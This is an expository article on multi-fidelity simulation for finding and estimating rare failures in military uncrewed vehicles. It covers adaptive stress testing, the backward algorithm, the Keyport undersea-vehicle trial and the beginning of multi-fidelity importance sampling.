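# Multi-fidelity simulation for finding rare failures in military autonomy

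## Why rare failures are expensive to find, and what a cheaper simulation leaves out

Multi-fidelity simulation means testing one system in simulators of different detail, usually a fast one that simplifies the world and a slow one that models it closely. Engineers use the fast simulator to choose which few cases to run in the slow one, or to make the estimate from those slow runs more precise. They need it most for systems that fail rarely, because if they pick cases at random, nearly all the slow runs will end without a failure.

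Military autonomy is one such field. The term covers software that chooses the maneuvers of an uncrewed aircraft, ship or undersea vehicle while a human commander gives only general orders. The US armed forces are now testing this software in live trials. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders in flight to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed Anduril jet in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. The jet's own software carried out the orders, maneuvering and performing simulated combat tasks. On October 26, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation, according to the company's account in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). The Navy is moving at a similar pace. *US Navy selects companies for at-sea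 MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in late May it chose seven companies to compete for a contract for medium uncrewed ships. By the end of September, it had finished a first phase of tests at sea and planned to buy 30 of the ships, according to *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (Naval Today, 2026).

Before any test, testers have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) give a simple example from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their simulated undersea vehicle had to cross a 2-kilometer area containing three square obstacles, reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. They scored each run on whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it came back. The two scores can differ, because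 a vehicle that turns back before reaching the goal fails its mission but survives.

Six numbers defined each test case in that study, the east and north positions of the three obstacles. Testing every combination of only ten values for each number would take a million runs. A realistic scenario, meaning one fully specified test case, needs many more numbers to describe the starting positions, the weather or sea state, the behavior of every other actor, and disturbances such as gusts and sensor noise. Testers can't run every possible scenario, so they draw a sample from an operating distribution, the probabilities with which they expect scenarios to occur in use.

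### The cost of plain random testing

The failure probability p is the chance that a scenario from the operating distribution ends in failure. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw n scenarios at random, run them all and divide the number of failures by n. If a failure counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, the result of a single run has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

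For rare events the standard error means little until one compares it with p itself. An error of one percentage point hardly matters if p is 30%, but it swamps a p of 0.1%. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error e:

e = √( (1 − p) / (n p) )

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, start from the same expression in their work on power grids, where the arithmetic of rare events is no different. Solving for n gives the number of runs:

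n = (1 − p) / (p e²)

Estimating a failure probability of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes n = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01), or 99,900 runs. A failure ten times rarer needs about ten times as many runs, and halving the relative error requires four times as many. When p is small, the expected number of failures, n times p, is close to 1/e², so an estimate with a 10% relative error takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are. This helps with planning because the tester does not know p in advance.

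A standard error of 10% is a loose target, because the estimate will still miss by more than 10% about one time in three. Iyanda and Arief ask for an estimate within 10% at 95% confidence, which takes nearly four times as many runs, or about 400/p. At p = 0.1%, that is about 400,000 runs.

If a run takes one hour, 100,000 runs take more than eleven years on one machine. If the simulator is pure software, a thousand machines could finish them in just over four days, which is workable but expensive. If each run needs physical equipment, the number of parallel runs is limited by how much equipment someone can buy and staff, and ten test benches would take about fourteen months. The results also apply to only one version of the autonomy software, so a developer who changes the software every few weeks has to ask each time how much of the old evidence still holds.

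Live testing falls far short of these numbers. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, the General Atomics entry in the same Air Force program, crashed shortly after takeoff. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president said that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, while the new fighter autopilot had flown about 43. If those 43 flights were independent draws with one failure among them and no change of software, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure probability would run from about 0.06% to about 12%, a roughly two-hundredfold range. Even that assumption is generous, because General Atomics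 changed the software after the crash.

### What each test environment leaves out

Developers can test in several cheaper settings before they reach a runway or a harbor. People usually picture these as a ladder, with cost and detail rising together.

Mission-level simulation is the lowest-fidelity level and plays out a whole operation with many vehicles. Each vehicle is little more than a point moving along a route, and each sensor is a rule, such as a probability of detection at a given range. A short script often replaces the autonomy software. Such a simulation can run far faster than real time and can expose poor tactics, exhausted fuel or vehicles that get in one another's way. It cannot show how a vehicle would handle or what its sensors would pick up, and where a script replaces the autonomy software, it cannot expose faults in that software.

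One level up in fidelity, the real decision software steers a vehicle with a simplified motion model that limits speed, turn rate and acceleration but leaves out waves against the hull and airflow over the wing. The software typically receives a list of nearby objects with their true positions, perhaps with some random noise added. The undersea vehicle of Mullins and colleagues is at about this level, with a sonar defined by a 1,000-meter range and a 60-degree field of view. Random noise does not represent real perception errors well, though, because real errors tend to persist. A real detector may lose a small boat in glare for ten seconds, which can be long enough to cause a collision. These simulators often leave out the autopilot too. If the simulated aircraft follows every commanded path exactly, the fault that brought down the YFQ-42A cannot occur, however many runs are made.

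Sensor-level simulation generates raw sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or sonar echoes, and runs the full perception software on it. It usually includes a detailed model of the vehicle's motion. It takes much more computation than simpler simulations because the simulator must produce every frame and the perception software must process it. It still leaves out the vehicle's actual computer, with its delays and faults, and any physical effects that the modelers did not think of or lacked the resources to include.

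In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the system's real processor or sensors on a bench and feed them signals from a simulated world. Writing as chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, Werner (2023) explains in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* why software alone is not enough. A special-purpose circuit can respond to an input in under a microsecond, while an ordinary processor may need 50 microseconds or more for the same logic, and parallel computing cannot close that gap.

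Tests with the real hardware also normally have to run in real time. Suppose a flight computer reads its motion sensors and corrects its commands 100 times a second, timed by its own clock. If the simulated world ran at ten times normal speed, the computer would make only ten corrections per simulated second and calculate speeds and angles with a time step ten times too short. The test would then not show how the control system behaves in flight. Engineers can sometimes drive a processor from an external clock, but radios, cameras and motors still operate in real time, so a one-hour mission normally takes an hour. Hardware tests are also harder to repeat. A software simulator can reproduce a fully specified scenario exactly, but small variations in hardware timing may turn a near miss into a collision.

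Mixed tests, which fall between bench tests and open-range tests, combine a real vehicle with simulated ones. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which two real jet-powered target drones, flying under Hivemind, defended patrol areas against two simulated adversaries on the orders of a virtual F/A-18. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The airframe, the air and the weapon release are real in such a test, but the opponent is only as realistic as the model used to simulate it.

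A live range, the highest-fidelity option, provides real physics throughout but allows very few runs. Werner considers comprehensive live testing impossible for the systems now in development, for environmental, financial, safety, secrecy and ethical reasons. A range also omits some real conditions, because testers can't choose the weather, colleagues play the enemy, and safety officers will not approve the scenarios in which a collision is most likely.

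The ladder is a simplification because fidelity has many dimensions. A mission-level simulation with forty vehicles may represent a large battle better than a test range that can field two. A simulator has low or high fidelity only for a given question. In the multi-fidelity methods covered here, the low-fidelity simulator is fast and simplifies or omits sensing, dynamics or parts of the autonomy software, while the high-fidelity simulator is slow or costly and models them in detail. These methods use the high-fidelity result as the reference by convention, which doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Werner lists among the open risks that the models may "still turn out to be wrong" after all the rigorous work.

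### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures happen

Finding one failure takes far fewer runs than the 100,000 needed to estimate the failure probability, p. With p = 0.1%, random sampling finds the first failure after 1,000 runs on average. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 runs.

A search can do better still because it doesn't have to sample at random. It can test crowded channels and bad visibility directly, without correcting for how uncommon those conditions are. Mullins and colleagues built their tool for this kind of work. It looks for scenarios where a small change makes the vehicle fail instead of succeed, so that a test range can use its few live runs on them. One reproducible failure is often enough for a developer, since it gives the engineers something to fix.

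But the number of failures a directed search finds doesn't show how often they would occur in operation. The search may find fifty collisions in one arrangement of ships that a fleet would meet once in a century, and only one collision in an arrangement it would meet every month. If 3,000 random draws produce no failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below about 0.1%. A directed search that finds no failure in 3,000 runs doesn't support such a bound, because it may have been looking in the wrong region.

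An estimate of the failure probability can support a decision that a system is safe enough to field, but it requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in operation. This is a problem in defense. A carmaker can measure those frequencies by recording ordinary traffic, but a navy has to guess how an opponent will behave, and an opponent who learns of a weakness will make the scenarios that expose it more frequent. A failure probability of 0.1% always assumes some mix of scenarios. Whether a failure found by search exists does not depend on that mix, though how much it matters does.

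### A running example, and the two ways a cheap simulator can be wrong

An invented case will make the later methods easier to compare. An uncrewed vessel has to cross a busy strait without passing too close to any other ship. In the high-fidelity simulator, where a run takes one hour, it fails in 0.1% of scenarios from the operating distribution. The low-fidelity simulator needs 0.01 hour per run, or 36 seconds, and reports a failure in 0.2% of scenarios. Both simulators show a failure in 0.08%. None of these numbers describes a real vessel or a real simulator. In 100,000 scenarios the expected counts are:

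| | Fails in high fidelity | Does not fail in high fidelity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulator reports a failure | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Low-fidelity simulator reports no failure | 20 | 99,780 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The low-fidelity simulator flagged the 200 scenarios in the top row. Of these, 120 are spurious failures, which do not occur in the high-fidelity simulator. The 20 in the row below are missed failures, which occur only in the high-fidelity simulator.

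The simplifications described above can cause both kinds of error. If the low-fidelity motion model gives the vessel a wider turning circle than the detailed hull model does, the simulation will produce spurious close passes that the vessel would in fact avoid. If the simulation also gives the autonomy software the true position of every ship, the software never loses a fishing boat among radar echoes from the waves, and the simulation misses the failures that would result.

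Recall and precision summarize the low-fidelity simulator's errors. Recall is the share of high-fidelity failures that it also flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that also fail in high fidelity, here 80 out of 200, or 0.4. Both are needed to judge a simulator because, as Iyanda and Arief point out, high recall is easy to get by predicting a failure every time. In the strait, a simulator that did so would be useless despite its recall of 1, because its precision would be 0.001.

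Overall agreement is a worse guide than either ratio. The two simulators in the example agree on 99,860 of 100,000 scenarios. A simulator that always reported success would agree with the detailed one on 99,900 and flag no failures. A developer who advertises 99.9% agreement between a fast model and a detailed one has therefore shown very little about rare failures.

Two simulators with the same failure rate can still fail in different scenarios, and in principle they may have no failures in common. If the low-fidelity simulator had produced 20 spurious failures instead of 120, its failure rate would have been exactly right, but a fifth of its failures would have been in the wrong scenarios. Precision and recall also depend on the operating distribution. Moving the vessel from the strait to the open ocean may change both, even if the simulators stay the same.

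By the formula above, plain random testing in high fidelity takes 99,900 hours to reach a relative standard error of 10%. The four months between the Navy's choice of competitors and its announcement of a purchase contain only about 2,900 hours. A failure probability of 0.1% still matters, because if thirty such vessels each met one scenario a day, there would be about eleven failures a year.

The low-fidelity simulator alone would reach the same relative error in about 500 hours, but its estimate would be 0.2%, twice the reference value. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting it.

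Engineers disagree about what a low-fidelity simulator can still be used for despite what it leaves out. It could propose scenarios for a high-fidelity simulator to confirm, or set the probabilities for sampling high-fidelity runs (importance sampling). It could also provide an average that a few high-fidelity runs then correct (control variates), or be one of two options in a method that chooses which simulator to run next. In defense, all of these uses are subject to accreditation, the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use.

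## Search in the cheap simulator, then confirm in the expensive one

Testers need to trust a low-fidelity simulator least when they use it only as a screen. They run many scenarios in it and rerun only the failures in the high-fidelity simulator. Nobody has to rely on the low-fidelity result alone, because every failure reported to the developers has occurred in both simulators.

Screening suits developers, who need failures they can reproduce and fix more than they need a failure probability. They don't care how the search found a failure or how many harmless scenarios the low-fidelity simulator flagged.

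### What screening costs and what it misses

In the strait example, 100,000 low-fidelity runs take 1,000 hours and flag 200 scenarios. Rerunning those 200 in high fidelity takes another 200 hours and confirms 80 failures. The total is 1,200 hours, or 15 hours per failure. Random high-fidelity runs would take 1,000 hours per failure, so they would find about one in the same 1,200 hours.

The cost of each confirmed failure depends on four numbers:

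cost per confirmed failure = (c / f + h) / precision

Here c and h are the hours that a low-fidelity run and a high-fidelity run take, and f is the share of scenarios that the low-fidelity simulator flags. In the strait, this gives (0.01 / 0.002 + 1) / 0.4, or 15 hours, so a tester who wants only one failure can expect to find it within a day.

In this example, screening saves time even if most flagged failures are spurious. If precision fell from 0.4 to 0.04 and the simulator still flagged 0.2% of scenarios, finding a confirmed failure would take 150 hours, far less than the 1,000 needed without screening. Screening stops saving time only when precision drops below 0.6%.

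Missed failures are a harder problem, because nobody reruns the 20 or so scenarios in which they occur. More low-fidelity runs wouldn't raise recall above 0.8. A million of them would lead to about 800 confirmed failures and leave about 200 undetected. The tester could sample the unflagged scenarios in high fidelity, but only one in 4,990 of them fails, so finding each missed failure would take about 4,990 hours.

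Screening with a recall of 0.8 may also miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose all 20 missed failures begin with a lost radar contact, which the low-fidelity simulator cannot show. Screening will then find every failure caused by bad maneuvers but not these, however long it runs. Because screening misses some failures, the 80 confirmed in 100,000 scenarios give only a lower bound of about 0.08% on the failure probability.

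### Searching for the most likely failure

Drawing low-fidelity scenarios at random is also wasteful, since 499 out of 500 in the example produce no failure. If a failure requires a particular series of disturbances, random sampling may miss it even in a fast simulator. Adaptive stress testing (AST) replaces random sampling with a guided search.

In adaptive stress testing (AST), a separate program called the solver controls the surroundings of the system under test. At each time step it chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the amount of noise in a sensor reading. The simulator then advances one step and returns whether a failure has occurred and how probable that step was. The solver doesn't need access to the code of the system under test, which helps when a contractor keeps that code secret.

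Koren and Kochenderfer state the problem formally in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019). With s for the state of the simulation, a for the disturbances and E for the set of failure states, the solver has to

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

In words, it looks for the most probable course of events that ends in a failure. It approximates the answer by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. The reward at each step is:

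- 0 if a failure has occurred;
- minus infinity if time has run out without a failure;
- log P(aₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbances, in all other cases.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure path with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Suppose an ordinary gust has a probability of 0.5 at each step and a violent gust a probability of 0.01. A path with nine ordinary gusts and one violent gust scores about −10.8, and a path with eight ordinary and two violent gusts scores about −14.8. If both paths end in a collision, the solver ranks the first higher because it is 50 times as probable.

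In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons for seeking the most likely failure. It shows developers a failure mode they can address, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. But the bound applies to each path separately, so a million less likely paths may still add up to a high failure probability. It also holds only if the solver has found the most likely path, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

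### Carrying a failure from one simulator to the other

Adaptive stress testing (AST) can take thousands of runs, which is too many for most high-fidelity simulators. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore run it in low fidelity first. They then use a failure from that search as the starting point for a second, shorter search in high fidelity. Replaying the failure unchanged might not reproduce it, because a small difference between the simulators may turn a collision into a near miss.

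That second search adapts the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A player of that game has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, so a program that starts from the beginning rarely learns anything. Salimans and Chen gave their program a recording of one successful game and let it practice the ending first. Koren and colleagues use a recorded failure in the same way:

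1. AST finds a failure in the low-fidelity simulator. The recorded run becomes the demonstration.
2. The testers convert the demonstration into a form that the high-fidelity simulator accepts. Where the low-fidelity simulator used steps of 0.5 seconds and the high-fidelity one used 0.1 seconds, they repeated each disturbance five times.
3. The high-fidelity simulator starts ten steps before the end of the demonstration. The solver varies the disturbances from there and learns which ones lead to a failure.
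4. Whenever a batch of runs contains a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier. The solver has already learned how to cause a failure from the later point, so it has only a short stretch to add.
5. If the solver reaches a set limit of training rounds without a failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the method drops the demonstration as spurious.

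The original backward algorithm moved to an earlier start only when the solver did at least as well as the demonstration. Koren and colleagues relaxed this rule so that the solver only has to find a failure. They also allow five moves without finding one, because the end of a low-fidelity path is sometimes too different from any high-fidelity failure. An earlier start gives the solver more time to steer toward a related failure that exists in high fidelity.

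In the strait, a low-fidelity simulator with too wide a turning circle might show the vessel passing too close to a ferry. If the high-fidelity simulator starts just before that moment, the vessel turns away in time. Starting it earlier lets the solver try a stronger current or a later turn by the ferry. If none of these changes leads to a close pass, the method drops the scenario. If one does, the tester has found a real failure that a plain replay would have discarded.

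Koren and colleagues argue that dropping a spurious failure takes little computation, because runs that start near the end are short. Their case studies do not measure how much it takes, since every search they report found a failure, but their settings suggest it could be considerable. They trained in batches of 5,000 simulation steps, so five unsuccessful starting points with one full batch each would take 25,000 steps, while replaying a run from their first case study takes 50. A tester with many flagged scenarios might do better to replay them all once and use the backward algorithm only on those that nearly fail.

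The method also requires a simulator that can start in the middle of a run. Many software simulators can do this by saving and restoring their state, but a test bench with a real flight computer and radio usually has to run the mission from the beginning each time, so short runs save much less time.

### What the case studies measured

Four of the five case studies in the 2021 paper compare two versions of the same simulator that differ in only one way. In each version, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian steps into the road, and a collision counts as a failure. The car is controlled by a simple driver model that ignores pedestrians until they are in the street and then brakes as if for a slow vehicle.

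In the first study, the low-fidelity version used longer time steps, and in the second it rounded every state variable to one decimal place. In the third, it left out the tracker, a filter that smooths noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position. In the fourth, it replaced a detailed perception system, which builds a map from simulated laser measurements, with simple noisy readings.

The table gives the number of simulation steps each search needed to find a failure. In the "preloaded" column, the solver began the high-fidelity search with what it had learned in low fidelity. In the "from scratch" column, it began with only the demonstration.

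| Difference | High-fidelity steps, direct AST | High-fidelity steps, from scratch | High-fidelity steps, preloaded | Low-fidelity steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 15,230 (34.0%) | 25,600 |
| Dynamics (rounding) | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 2,840 (6.1%) | 57,200 |
| Tracker | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 2,750 (6.1%) | 112,000 |
| Perception | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | not possible | 100,000 |

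The percentages count only high-fidelity steps, so the saving depends on how much compute a low-fidelity step takes. Counting both kinds, the tracker search from scratch takes 130,600 steps, nearly three times as many as direct AST. It saves compute only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about 23% of the compute of a high-fidelity one. At the 100-to-1 ratio of the strait example, including the low-fidelity steps raises the total only from 41.5% to 44% of the compute direct AST uses. The perception search used fewer steps than direct AST even with both kinds counted equally, 106,330 against 135,000.

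Preloading gave the lowest numbers, but it was unreliable. In other trials by Koren and colleagues, preloaded searches found no failure where a search from scratch succeeded. They suspect that the solver had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances in low fidelity and no longer explored enough. They advise trying a preloaded search first and starting again from scratch if it finds nothing. In the perception study, preloading was impossible because the two versions took different sets of disturbances as input.

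The failures found through low fidelity were also more probable than those from direct AST in all four comparisons, which is evidence that the shortcut does not lead only to far-fetched accidents. But the paper reports one result per method, with no measure of variation across repeated searches, and reinforcement learning results can vary a great deal between runs. The finding that the savings are large is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

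The fifth study used two separate simulators. After 265,450 steps in the simple one, the method found a collision in Nvidia's DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator, in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that rate of about nine seconds per step, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four and a half days. Koren and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and report no direct search in DriveSim for comparison. The simple driver model still controlled the car, so the run did not test the method on a complete autonomy system.

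The four controlled comparisons are an easier case than defense simulation, because each uses two versions of one program with a single difference between them, and such versions are likely to share most of their failures. A mission-level model of an air battle has much less in common with a test bench that includes a real flight computer.

Koren and colleagues hope that most high-fidelity failures also appear in low fidelity, but accept that some may have "no close analog" there. A search that starts from a low-fidelity failure may make these harder to find, because it uses its high-fidelity runs elsewhere. They consider this a minor concern when the goal is to find one likely and instructive failure, but a possibly critical flaw when the goal is to estimate the total failure probability. In the strait, the backward algorithm might recover a few of the 20 missed failures if they resemble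 flagged ones, but it cannot reach the failures that begin with a lost radar contact.

Some later methods use reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimization to choose a simulator for each run, instead of always using the low-fidelity simulator before the high-fidelity one.

### From simulated boundaries to tests in the water

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has used screening to choose live tests of undersea vehicles, with a real vehicle on a Navy range in place of the high-fidelity simulator. The software is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which Mullins and colleagues used in 2017 on the simulated vehicle with three obstacles.

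RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario changes the outcome, rather than for the most likely failure. For example, if an obstacle moves a few meters and closes a channel, the vehicle may abandon its mission. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) argue that expensive field tests are wasted where the outcome is already certain. Two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes also help an engineer find the cause, because so little differs between them.

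The search begins with scenarios spread across the whole test space and then concentrates on likely boundaries. To decide what to run next, it compares each candidate scenario with its K nearest neighbors, the most similar scenarios it has already run. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives each candidate the score

I = ασ + βV

where σ is the variance of the neighbors' outcomes and V is a measure of how far away those neighbors are. A high σ means that similar scenarios have ended differently, so a boundary probably runs nearby. A high V means that the search has hardly looked there yet. The weights α and β set the balance between refining known boundaries and exploring. When the search ends, RAPT groups the scenarios by outcome and pairs each one with its closest neighbor in another group.

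Random effects make the boundaries harder to find. An undersea vehicle can't use GPS while submerged, so its estimate of its position drifts, and the same scenario may end safely in one run and inside a forbidden area in the next. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In their simulations, more drift widened the boundaries until they covered the entire test space, and the search could no longer focus on any part of it. Replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, gave clearer results. These measures still showed where the vehicle changed its decision, even when drift made it miss the target.

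### The trial at Keyport

In November 2017, the APL team tested RAPT's predictions at the Navy's undersea test range at Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, five feet long and about 60 pounds. Thirteen numbers defined each scenario, including the start time (which set the tide), the battery charge, the positions of forbidden areas and the period in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit. The team had about 120,000 simulated scenarios and enough time on the range for 24 runs in the water.

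Mullins reports that the team picked five boundary pairs, ten scenarios in all, and ran 2,000 slightly altered copies of each scenario in simulation. Most of the ten were closer to a boundary than the original data had indicated, and some lay near boundaries the search had not found. For the two most sensitive pairs, the team prepared spare versions with the scenarios moved further apart.

The spares were needed because the tidal data the team received bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated speed. Mullins describes the vehicle as faster than simulated in the general account but slower in the account of one pair. The vehicle generally behaved as if it had more battery charge and later deadlines than planned.

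| Boundary | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Vehicle enters a forbidden area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Vehicle gives up a waypoint close to a forbidden area | Showed the predicted decision, but the rest of the route differed |
| Vehicle breaks off its survey to transmit in time | Appeared only after the team altered the scenarios |
| Vehicle returns to finish its survey after transmitting | Appeared only after the team altered the scenarios, and one vehicle run ended earlier than predicted |
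| Vehicle transmits before starting its survey | Matched the simulation, with one run of each scenario before bad weather |

Mullins concludes that the vehicle showed all the targeted behaviors and that the trial validated the simulation. That is fair for the kinds of decision the vehicle makes, but the simulation was less reliable about the exact conditions under which each decision changes, since only two of the five pairs matched without qualification. Boundary cases are hard for a low-fidelity simulator to predict because a small error in current or speed makes no difference in the middle of a safe region but changes the outcome at its edge.

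The choice of scenarios also made success more likely. The team preferred boundaries that it expected to reproduce in the field. It left out intermittent software faults, which are the ones testers most need help with, because it had no time to test them properly. The failures at Keyport were also not rare. In the simulated data, which the search had concentrated near boundaries, 57% of scenarios broke a safety rule.

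The trial also did not test the vehicle's ability to sense obstacles. It was impractical to place large obstacles in the water at the range, and the Iver2 had no sonar that could detect them, so the team marked forbidden areas on the map and had a simulated sonar report them to the vehicle. The trial included real currents and motion and the real navigation system, but perception was as simple as it had been in the simulator.

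Every scenario at Keyport came from a boundary that the simulator had predicted, so the trial provides some evidence about precision but none about recall. To learn about missed failures, the team would have had to use some of its 24 runs on scenarios that the simulator had predicted to be safe, which is difficult to justify when a range allows so few.

Mullins describes the trial as the first use of search-based testing to generate field tests, and the software stayed at Keyport for further use. In *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, Stankiewicz (2022) later applied similar methods to an uncrewed surface vessel and found several types of unexpected failure in simulation. He also compared successive versions of the autonomy software to find scenarios in which a new version did worse, which is useful because each software change puts earlier test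 results in doubt. In the APL-supported work, a 29-foot vessel also ran selected encounters on the water, such as overtaking another vessel and meeting two vessels that call for conflicting maneuvers.

### Rare events in mission-level simulation

Air Force analysts face a similar search problem at a larger scale when they study whether a new aircraft or tactic leads to surprising results in a battle with many participants. Braafladt (2023), in *Accelerated Simulation-Based Analysis of Emergent and Stochastic Behavior in Military Capability Design*, treats such surprises as rare, extreme events and looks for them with Bayesian optimization, which fits a surrogate (a statistical model that predicts simulator results) and uses it to choose each new run. The journal article *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) presents the approach,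 known as LANTERN.

Braafladt first compared the search with random sampling on artificial test problems and found a significant improvement. Braafladt then demonstrated the search on two scenarios in AFSIM, a mission-level simulation framework that the Air Force uses. One was an attack on enemy air defenses, where extreme results occur only in a small region of the scenario space. The other was an air battle of four aircraft against four, where the same starting conditions can lead to very different results, so the search has to look for conditions that occasionally produce an extreme one.

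Both demonstrations use only AFSIM, and Braafladt's summary does not mention rerunning the extreme events in a more detailed simulator. Braafladt calls this kind of military simulation high-fidelity, which makes sense for an analyst whose alternative is the simplified models of a tabletop exercise. For a tester of autonomy software, AFSIM would more often be the low-fidelity simulator, particularly where scripts stand in for the software that will fly the aircraft. The tester would still have to run the events that LANTERN finds with the real software to learn how many are real failures.

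## Let the cheap simulator choose the runs and the expensive one give the estimate

Screening in the strait example confirms 80 failures per 100,000 scenarios, which gives only a lower bound on the failure probability. Importance sampling estimates the probability itself. The tester draws scenarios from a biasing distribution, a version of the operating distribution altered to make failures common, and weights each result to correct for the change. In the multi-fidelity version, the tester uses the low-fidelity simulator to construct the biasing distribution and only high-fidelity runs to calculate the estimate.

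Supporters of this method say it requires little trust in the low-fidelity simulator. A poor one sends high-fidelity runs to the wrong places, so the tester needs more of them, but the estimate is still right on average. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026), a review of the field, makes the same claim, provided the biasing distribution leaves out no scenario that can occur. For rare failures, that condition is easy to meet in theory but hard to meet in practice with a limited number of runs.

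### How the weights undo the distortion

Let π(x) be the probability of scenario x under the operating distribution and q(x) its probability under the biasing distribution. Let I(x) be 1 if the scenario fails in high fidelity and 0 if it does not. The failure probability p adds up the probabilities of all failing scenarios:

p = Σ I(x) π(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, as long as q(x) is not zero:

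p = Σ I(x) [π(x) / q(x)] q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) π(x) / q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw m scenarios from q, run them in high fidelity and compute

estimate = (1/m) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x) / q(x)

For continuous quantities such as position or wind speed, π and q are probability densities and an integral replaces the sum over scenarios.

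Suppose fog covers the strait in 1% of crossings and the tester puts it in half of the runs. Each failure in fog then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in clear weather has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 runs produce 50 failures in fog and one in clear weather, the estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 1.98) / 1,000, or about 0.3%. The single clear-weather failure contributes nearly twice as much to the estimate as the 50 fog failures combined.

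Such weights also determine how much the estimate varies. The variance per run is

Σ I(x) π(x) w(x) − p²

and dividing it by m gives the variance of the estimate. A failure that is fairly likely in operation but that the tester seldom draws has a large weight, and a few of these can dominate the sum.

The ideal biasing distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in operation:

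q*(x) = I(x) π(x) / p

Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly p, so the variance would be zero and one run would give the right answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p and every failing scenario. Multi-fidelity importance sampling approximates it using the scenarios that fail in the low-fidelity simulator.

If q(x) is zero for a scenario that fails, the tester never draws that scenario, and the estimate omits its share of p however many runs follow. The support condition in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) prevents this by requiring q to be positive wherever π is positive. Strictly, q only has to be positive for the scenarios that fail, but a tester who doesn't know which ones fail has to cover every scenario where π is positive.

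The weights also require a value of π(x) for every scenario, so a library of hand-written test cases is not enough. In defense, part of π is a guess about how an opponent will behave. To try a different guess, the tester can recompute the weights without new simulator runs, as long as q covers the new distribution well.

### Fitting a distribution to the flagged scenarios

Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, introduced the algorithm on which most later versions build:

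1. Draw a large number of scenarios from the operating distribution and run them in the low-fidelity simulator.
2. Keep the flagged scenarios.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a sum of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own center and spread. This mixture is the biasing distribution q.
4. Draw new scenarios from q and run them in the high-fidelity simulator.
5. Multiply each high-fidelity failure by its weight π(x) / q(x) and average over all the runs.

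The tester does not use the low-fidelity result in the last step. If they did, the estimate for the strait would converge to 0.2%, the low-fidelity failure rate.

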